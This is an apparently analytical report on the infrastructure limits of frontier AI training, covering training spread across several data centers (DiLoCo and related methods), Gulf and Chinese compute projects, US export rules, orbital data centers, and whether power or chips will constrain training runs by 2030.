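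The network budget is probably too low, because it leaves out the transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels at 800 gigabits per second, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion. The network would then cost about 4 percent as much as constructing the data centers, which is still affordable.

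The power supply is a weaker part of the design. Epoch AI concedes that these plants probably couldn't lend so much capacity, and treats them as a sign of how much power is available nearby. The grid needs many of them at peak demand, so the data centers would have to use less power at those times. Every site also exceeds 200 MW, and Epoch AI's own figure for connection requests above that size is more than 55 months. Keeping each site below 200 MW would take more than 50 sites. Dividing the load makes it easier to find suitable locations and avoids the need for a 10 GW transmission line, but each site may still have a long wait for a connection.

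### Why the batch size matters most

If computation and communication never overlap, the delay over a whole run is

delay = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × (latency + gradient size ÷ bandwidth)

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Case | Computing time per step (s) | Synchronization per step (ms) | Delay to a 100-day run (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI's design | 4.8 | 216 | 4.5 |
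| Ring twice as long | 4.8 | 240 | 5.0 |
| Half the bandwidth | 4.8 | 408 | 8.6 |
| Five times the parameters, a fifth of the tokens | 10.6 | 984 | 9.3 |
| Batch of 730 million tokens | 3.2 | 216 | 6.8 |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 | 216 | 79 |

The distance between sites hardly matters, so a developer could choose sites across most of a continent. Batch size has a large effect on the length of the run. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, synchronization would nearly double it. Extra bandwidth would reduce the delay only up to a point. The smallest site's racks can send and receive 44 petabits per second in total, shared between two links. At 20 petabits per second on each link, the delay would still be 30 days, and even with unlimited bandwidth, latency would still add nine days.

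Epoch AI extrapolates its much larger batch from *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, researchers at the chip company Cerebras found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and doesn't depend on the size of the model, contrary to earlier work. Epoch AI assumes that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Scaling up the batch used for DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, by the same rule gives a batch of about 730 million tokens for the hypothetical run and a delay of about a week. The design would therefore still work if the rule holds, but the run would use 2,000 trillion tokens, more than 60 times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth.

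The calculation overstates the delay in one respect. Each training step computes the gradient for the model's last layers first, so the sites can begin sending that part while they compute the rest.

### Methods that synchronize less often

A developer can also let each site work alone for many steps before combining results. Google DeepMind researchers introduced such a method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, perhaps 30 or 500, then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last synchronization. The sites average these changes and apply the result to a shared model, using momentum, which moves the model further in directions where it has been moving consistently. Every site then continues from the shared model. With 100 steps between synchronizations, the sites send about a hundredth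 as much data as they would if they synchronized after every step.

The copies drift apart between synchronizations, so DiLoCo doesn't give the same result as ordinary training. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by the model's loss, its average error in predicting held-out text. With eight copies synchronizing every 30 steps, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, it was 0.29 percent higher with four copies and 0.19 percent lower with two.

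The lower loss with two copies came from the added momentum, not from dividing the work. DiLoCo with a single copy did just as well at that size.

These small differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute. In the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, lowering the loss by 0.29 percent takes about 6 percent more compute, and lowering it by 1.1 percent takes about 26 percent more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate with the number of copies, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute for the same result. A company that can afford the fiber would do better to synchronize at every step and accept a delay of 5 percent. However, the penalty has been shrinking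 as models grow, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo also works well with larger batches than ordinary training does.

Later versions reduce the waiting as well as the amount of data sent. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites synchronize one fragment of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels. This lowers the peak bandwidth required, but a slow or broken site can still delay the others.

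*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not have to wait for every group of chips. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can copy the model from a working one and rejoin. In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second when it sent 4-bit numbers.

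At the sizes tested, model quality was close to that of ordinary training. With eight groups, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 with ordinary training, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. Quality fell slightly with 16 groups in tests on a 2-billion-parameter model. The team thinks larger models and more training data would help, but the hypothetical 10 GW model is 8,000 times the size of the largest model in these comparisons.

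Other researchers are trying to reduce the waiting time and the drift between copies. In *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), each site keeps two sets of parameters and trains one while synchronizing the other, so no site waits or falls behind. LACCO gave lower loss than other methods that fully overlap communication with computation, but the tests went only up to 0.5 billion parameters and 16 workers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly instead of synchronizing them exactly, which makes training less vulnerable to communication failures.

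### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes most of the chip time. A site that only writes attempts needs a copy of the model, but the text it sends back takes up very little space. At four bytes per token, a billion tokens fill 4 gigabytes, while a single gradient in the 10 GW design fills 144,000 gigabytes.

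Updated copies of the model have to travel in the other direction, to the writing sites. Epoch AI explains that these sites can use versions two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next copy arrives. The startup Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that more than 800 machines or clusters helped train. Writing took four times as much compute as updating the model. The company then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

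Epoch AI's 10 GW design leaves out this advantage because it assumes ordinary pre-training throughout as a worst case. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a real run to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A developer could then generate text wherever it found a few hundred megawatts and update the model at its best-connected sites. It is uncertain how far this can go. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil cautions that people understand reinforcement learning less well than pre-training.

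### What companies have done

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Epoch guesses that there were two to four buildings, drawing 20 to 200 MW in total. Transformer reports that the first Gemini model was also trained across several data centers, at unknown distances from each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples but offers no evidence for either. It also shows a group of Google data centers spread over about 100 km in Iowa and Nebraska.

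In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that far, so bandwidth is a harder problem than latency.

Microsoft appears to be planning on the largest scale. It has described a network of large AI data centers, including its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, that would support training across several distant regions. According to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer, Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. That is over 24 times Epoch AI's network budget, though Microsoft's fiber presumably also carries ordinary cloud traffic. Even $10 billion would be only about 4 percent of the cost of the buildings and racks in the 10 GW design.

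In April 2026 Google reported training a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed that existing connections between data centers can provide (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The run was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism on the same links. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. It also reports the run's speed but not the model's quality. The new method ran about as fast across the country as in a single data center, which is better evidence than the 20-fold comparison.

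None of this is a documented frontier training run across distant sites. The newsletter Data Center Richness predicts that distributed computing will supplement giant clusters rather than replace them.

### Why developers still prefer one campus

Training across more sites creates more ways for a run to be interrupted. If each of 23 sites were unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be missing 11 percent of the time. With ordinary data parallelism, all the other sites would stop until the operator removed the missing one from the run. Saving checkpoints and scheduling also become more complicated.

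Decoupled DiLoCo could reduce the computing time lost to chip failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for data parallelism that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The 27 percent figure for data parallelism in Google's announcement is for a version that can't drop failed chips.

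A developer also has to deal with more regulators, hire workers in more places and get permits for fiber across state lines. Trenching is cheap compared with the rest of the project, but one missing permit can leave a gap in the fiber ring.

Spreading compute across several sites also limits which training methods a developer can use later, because separate sites can't run a method that needs constant heavy communication. A single campus can run such a method as well as any designed for several sites, so a company with one campus would have the advantage if researchers discovered a better method that needs this much communication.

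These drawbacks help explain why companies keep planning very large sites. Crusoe, for example, has designed a 1.8 GW data center in Wyoming that it says could grow to 10 GW. Epoch AI expects developers to get as much power as they can at each site and to link sites only when they have no better option. But utilities may prefer several smaller contracts, because they could more easily find new customers for the power if a developer left.

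A real network would probably have far fewer sites than Epoch AI's. Two to six campuses the size of Fairwater, at about 2.7 GW each, could supply the 4 to 16 GW that EPRI forecasts for the largest training run of 2030. Fewer sites would mean fewer links and permits, but each site would need a large grid connection or its own power plant.

### Training over the public internet

Some developers want to train models on computers that many different people own and connect through the ordinary internet. This is much harder than linking a company's own data centers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, a hundred-millionth of the bandwidth in the 10 GW design. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI.

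Methods such as DiLoCo make training across several sites manageable by letting each site train separately and synchronize only periodically. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect's contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for seven minutes. Erdil told the publication Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Epoch AI is more optimistic in its article on internet training, because developers could still combine several ways of sending less data.

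The article expresses more doubt about whether such projects can gather enough chips. As of December 2025, the projects' largest pre-training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, achieved about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, or 1/300 of what a leading AI data center could do. The compute used for training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

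Judging by the size of other large networks, Epoch AI thinks growth this fast could last three to six years, so it may end before internet training catches up. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin's network suggests a higher limit. It has about $30 billion of equipment, and that much money would pay for roughly a gigawatt AI site. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Frontier companies that run short of power can afford their own data centers and fiber, so they have little reason to train over the internet.

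## Building clusters abroad or in orbit

A developer that can't get enough power in the United States can look for it in another country. The cluster will need just as much electricity there, but the host country may be able to supply it sooner.

### What a developer gains and gives up

The biggest attraction of building abroad is a government that wants the project and controls the electricity system. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) argues that this coordination is a bigger advantage for the country than the energy. An American developer has to deal separately with a utility, a grid operator and several regulators.

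Gulf governments also bring capital, but building there doesn't seem cheaper than in the United States. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the first gigawatt of the UAE's largest project at $30 billion, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) puts it at about $38 billion. US sites cost $32 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt.

In return, the developer gives up some control over its model. A model's weights, the values of its parameters after training, fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. A training cluster has to hold all the weights, so the developer depends on local staff and courts to protect them and on the host government not to take them. US export law offers little protection. In November 2026 the Commerce Department removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland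 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was part of a 2025 rule that the government had never enforced.

A foreign site also depends on Washington for its chips, since the United States can require a license for each shipment.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the largest plan outside the United States and China, but very little of it has been built. The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi would have up to 5 GW of data centers on 26 square kilometers. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 MW were due in 2026. On November 23, Epoch AI still listed the whole site as under construction and projected that it would reach 1 GW of IT power in early 2028.

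Running at full load, the 5 GW campus would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the 173 terawatt-hours the UAE consumed in 2025. The UAE therefore has to build new plants. One project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock, and costs $6.1 billion. A 1 GW gas plant intended for data centers costs $980 million. Together they would supply two-fifths of the campus's demand, or less once cooling is included.

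Chip supply may limit the UAE's Stargate project more than power does. Under a preliminary deal in May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. The research firm TrendForce estimated that the first 200 MW would hold about 100,000 chips, which is G42's share for a year. At that density, the full gigawatt would need about 500,000 chips, or five years of G42's share.

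Newer chips would shorten this. Epoch AI projects that the finished site will have about two million H100-equivalents, which would take roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's R200 chips at their rated 8-bit speed. G42's share would still take more than two years to supply that many, so finishing in early 2028 probably requires some of the chips set aside for American companies.

### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al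 Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The attacks don't seem to have stopped work on the first phase. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at the builder, Khazna, said there had been no delivery delays because much of the equipment was already stored on site. Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about a year of the announcement. The company had reason to reassure its customers, but in October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* also described the first 200 MW as nearly finished.

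The other 4 GW are much less certain. Four of Reuters' sources said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. Reuters could not determine how much these changes would cost or how long they would take. G42 said the work was going as planned.

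Splitting up the campus makes the UAE less attractive, because each new site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. The National adds that separating the chips can reduce training performance. This is probably a smaller problem, since dedicated fiber could link the sites.

Air defenses can't remove the risk of attack for a company choosing where to put tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

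### Other countries

Saudi Arabia offers much the same advantages as the UAE and is also within range of Iranian missiles. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, said in 2025 that it was aiming for 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030.

Norway is safer, but the projects there are smaller. In July 2025 the companies Nscale and Aker announced a 230 MW site near Narvik, with plans for another 290 MW. Northern Norway has more hydropower than its residents and industries use, and cold air makes cooling cheaper. Northern Sweden has similar advantages. A site of this size could contribute to a training run spread across several sites, but it could not by itself host a run that needs several gigawatts.

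In October 2025 Google announced a gigawatt-scale AI campus in Visakhapatnam, India, and said it would invest $15 billion over five years. At recent costs, that would pay for less than half a gigawatt of data center and chips, so either partners will cover much of the remaining cost or the full gigawatt will come later. In South Korea, SK Group and Amazon began work in 2025 on a site of about 100 MW in Ulsan. South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory but imports nearly all its fuel, so spare power is not the main reason to build there.

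Malaysia has built more than most of these countries have announced. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding around 3 GW of data centers over a few years. That figure covers data centers of all kinds, and Patel attributed much of the growth to Chinese companies such as ByteDance.

Foreign sites are still smaller than the largest American ones. The largest operating and planned sites in Epoch AI's November ranking are all in the United States, and the fifth-largest planned site should reach 1,531 MW, about 50% more than Stargate UAE.

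### US rules on exporting chips

The current US export rules for advanced AI chips took effect on November 19, 2026, replacing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers. About 40 countries already needed licenses for these chips, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

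| Country | Announced capacity | US license for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW, with the first 1 GW under construction | Required, except for deals involving only preapproved companies |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 GW by 2030 | Required |
| Malaysia | About 3 GW over a few years, for all data centers | Required since November 2026, with the exemption for US companies |
| India | A gigawatt-scale campus | Not required for the country as a whole |
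| Norway | 520 MW at Narvik | Not required for the country as a whole |
| South Korea | About 100 MW at Ulsan | Not required for the country as a whole |

Under a second part of the rule, which applies everywhere, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With cooling and other equipment, 750 H100s draw only about 1.1 MW, so almost any serious AI customer from China would exceed the limit. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer can't stay below the limit by splitting its rentals among them.

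The rule can also affect chips already installed. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data center must get authorization before starting to serve such a customer. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to obtain a license. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could delay a project, reduce its revenue and lower the value of its collateral.

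For an American developer, the new requirements are mostly paperwork, though Commerce can add more countries. They are harder on Chinese developers, who have been going abroad for chips they can't buy at home. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, mentions accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

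### China's power and its chips

China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips. Its generating capacity grew by about 430 GW in 2024, to roughly 3,350 GW, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 49 GW that year, according to its Energy Information Administration, though that figure excludes rooftop solar and the Chinese figure includes it. Most of China's new capacity was solar (about 277 GW) and wind (about 80 GW). Even at PJM's low accreditation rates, these would count as 63 GW, more than the full rated output of the new American plants.

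Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 MW of IT power. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or 5.5 percent by the more recent estimate for Colossus 2. Dividing power by capacity gives

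Horinger: 170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent

Colossus 2: 946 MW ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent

The Chinese site needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing capacity, partly because its chips are less efficient. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 2.25 trillion for Nvidia's B200, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025) in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei also has to connect more chips to reach the same speed. Its CloudMatrix 384 system draws 559 kW, compared with 145 kW for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

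The Horinger figure may not be independent evidence of this gap. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment and checked the result against the substation and backup generators. It then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips are inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. This works out to 1,500 watts per chip, almost the same as in a CloudMatrix system, so the estimate may partly reflect that system's known power use.

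Horinger's next building could be even less efficient. Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. It will use the Ascend 950, which has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three-quarters. Many of the 910C's processor dies came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, a Chinese company with less advanced equipment.

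Construction at Horinger has also been slower, despite the country's ample power. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the site reached 170 MW almost three years later. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months.

### Whether cheap power can make up for worse chips

Tom's Hardware argues, in discussing CloudMatrix, that a country with enough cheap electricity can run more chips, and notes that electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At Horinger's efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take 2.3 GW of IT power instead of 0.95 GW. Before cooling, the electricity would cost about $1.1 billion a year at that $56 price, compared with $830 million for Colossus 2 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra cost of about $300 million a year is less than 1 percent of what Colossus 2 cost to build. The extra 1.4 GW is about a third of one percent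 of the capacity China added in 2024.

So China could supply the extra power if it had the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing capacity to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by computing capacity, and at most 6 percent within the uncertainty of the estimate. Huawei's 2026 chips would together have less computing capacity than Colossus 2 alone, and at Horinger's efficiency they would need less than 2 GW.

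High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory and that another 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much of this memory as China produced that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

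Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company did not have enough chip capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year's production of that chip. DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models and may not use them for training.

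The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the same case but overstates it, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from 2026 would bring Huawei to nearly four times Nvidia's output this year. The paper's more useful example is that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. At the usual 1,500 watts per chip, they would need about 4.5 GW, which China could easily supply.

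China's surplus of power would matter much more if its chip shortage eased. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says that SMIC could make large numbers of Ascend chips if it raised its yield, the share of chips that work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it learns to make the most advanced chip-printing machines while American developers run short of power. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have such machines before 2030. Huawei plans to make up for the lack of them by stacking layers of circuits, but the first AI chip made that way is also due in 2030.

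### Solar-powered computing in orbit

Some companies want to avoid relying on the grid by putting AI chips on satellites. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, solar panels get almost continuous sunlight. About 1,360 watts reach each square meter, so panels that convert a quarter of this would need about 3 square kilometers to produce a gigawatt. On the ground, supplying a gigawatt of solar power around the clock takes about 144 square kilometers, plus batteries.

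In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research program that would put the company's own AI chips on clusters of satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers, shortly before it merged with xAI.

Getting rid of heat is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate it:

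heat per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

with temperature in kelvins. A radiator at 47°C (320 K) with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off about 535 watts per square meter from each side. A gigawatt would therefore take almost a square kilometer of two-sided radiators, and somewhat more to make up for heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. This is less than the area of the solar panels. Heat rejection doesn't rule out orbital computing, but the radiators and their coolant add weight.

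The cost of launching satellites depends on their weight. If they weigh 20 kilograms for each kilowatt they supply, enough satellites to supply a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes, and a rocket carrying 100 tonnes would have to fly 200 times to launch them. At $1,500 per kilogram, a commonly cited price for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, the launches would cost $30 billion, about as much as a gigawatt data center on the ground. At the $200 per kilogram that Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s, they would cost $4 billion. That is slightly less than the cost of an off-grid power plant for a gigawatt site, but it doesn't include the satellites themselves.

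SpaceX has proposed launching a million tonnes of satellites a year to add 100 GW of computing annually. The proposal assumes half the weight per kilowatt used above, but it would still take 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day, each carrying 100 tonnes.

Training in orbit is also difficult because the satellites have to exchange data, as racks in a data center do. Laser links carry more data over short distances, so Google's design places 81 satellites in a formation about 2 kilometers across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory, Google has demonstrated a laser link that carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction. If each satellite supplied 30 kW, the formation would have about 2.4 MW, a four-hundredth of Colossus 2's IT power. A frontier run would need hundreds of such formations linked together. Failed chips would also be hard to replace.

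Only a small amount of AI hardware had been launched into orbit by the end of 2025. A Chinese group launched 12 satellites with AI processors and laser links that year, and in November the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, which it used to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. These tests can show whether the chips survive radiation and whether the links work, but orbital clusters are very unlikely to provide a gigawatt of training capacity by 2030.

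### New supply or a shortage moved elsewhere

Whether a foreign site adds to the world's supply of power for AI depends on where its electricity comes from. The UAE's new gas plant needs turbines, and while the main makers are sold out, each turbine it gets from them makes another buyer wait longer. The Emirati solar project does add to the power that AI can use in a given year, because panels are not scarce, and so does Norwegian hydropower that would otherwise go unused.

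Building clusters abroad doesn't increase the supply of chips, so it raises total training compute only if American sites can't power all the chips available. Otherwise, it moves chips that could have run in the US. Nvidia's 2026 output would need roughly 11 to 20 GW of IT power, based on estimates of 0.5 to 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent for Stargate UAE and Colossus 2. Even if Stargate UAE is built on schedule, it would have room for only 5 to 9 percent of that output.

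## Whether power, chips or money has been scarcest so far

It is hard to tell whether American developers have more chips than they can power, because AI companies don't publish how many of their chips are unused for lack of electricity. Outsiders have to judge from indirect signs.

If power were the binding constraint, companies would have chips they could not switch on and finished data centers without electricity. Buyers would pay steep premiums to get power sooner. Chip prices would weaken, because companies would have little use for more chips they could not power. If chips were the binding constraint, there would be powered data centers with empty racks, and chip makers would have order backlogs and rising prices.

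These signs can mislead. Companies normally buy chips some months before installing them, so a few are always in storage. A company that expects to be short of power may also order fewer chips, in which case it has no idle chips even though power is limiting it.

A rough worldwide comparison shows no sign of a large backlog of chips waiting for power. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers with 20.4 GW of facility power in total. In September, the sites it tracked held 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If that share is now about half, all AI data centers have roughly 40 GW. The chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, so there seems to be enough power for all of them and some of those sold in 2026. This comparison would not reveal a backlog of a few months. It is also partly circular, because Epoch AI estimates some sites' power from their chips.

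### The 2024 ranking

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030: power, chips, training data and the "latency wall", a limit on speed that arises because some training steps must happen in sequence.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
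| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the first limit on training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. It still thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would likely be feasible by 2030.

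Epoch AI estimated the power needed for such a run by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Better chips would cut the power needed to a quarter, 8-bit arithmetic would halve it again, and longer training would cut it to a third of that, leaving about 6 GW. Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share for one run, or about 8 GW. Power was therefore the scarcest input in the estimate, but there was just enough of it.

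The 30 GW estimate now looks far too low. The United States may already have had 15 GW at the end of 2025, and the cautious estimate given earlier would bring it to 72 GW by 2030. Under the 2024 shares, a single run could use 19 GW of that total, enough for about 6 × 10^29 FLOP at the 2024 report's ratio of compute to power. The report's central estimate for chips was 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Power would therefore still be the tighter limit, but the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and the chip estimate is as old as the 30 GW estimate.

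### Five sites that were due to reach 1 GW

In November 2025 Epoch AI named five data centers that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later data are mostly for IT power, so the table converts IT power to facility power using a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon's site, 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene, and both values for Microsoft's and Meta's sites. A site passes 1 GW of facility power at 833 MW of IT power with a PUE of 1.2, and at 714 MW with a PUE of 1.4.

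| Site | Forecast for 2026 | When it passed 1 GW | Facility power in late November (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | Between February 9 and March 23 | 1.2 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | Between April 6 and June 15 | 1.7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March, borderline | Not yet | 0.8–0.9 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | Not yet | 0.8–0.9 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | July | About November 1 | 1.2 |

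Two of the five had passed 1 GW by the end of July, and a third had by November. All three were late. New Carlisle came closest to its date. It had 626 MW of IT power in early February and 910 MW by March 23, according to Epoch AI.

Elon Musk said in January that Colossus 2 was running at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reported that satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 MW. Epoch AI's January estimate of 239 MW of IT power also implies about a third of a gigawatt of facility power. By April 6 the site's computing capacity had doubled, which would put its facility power at roughly 670 MW. By mid-June the site had passed 1.3 GW.

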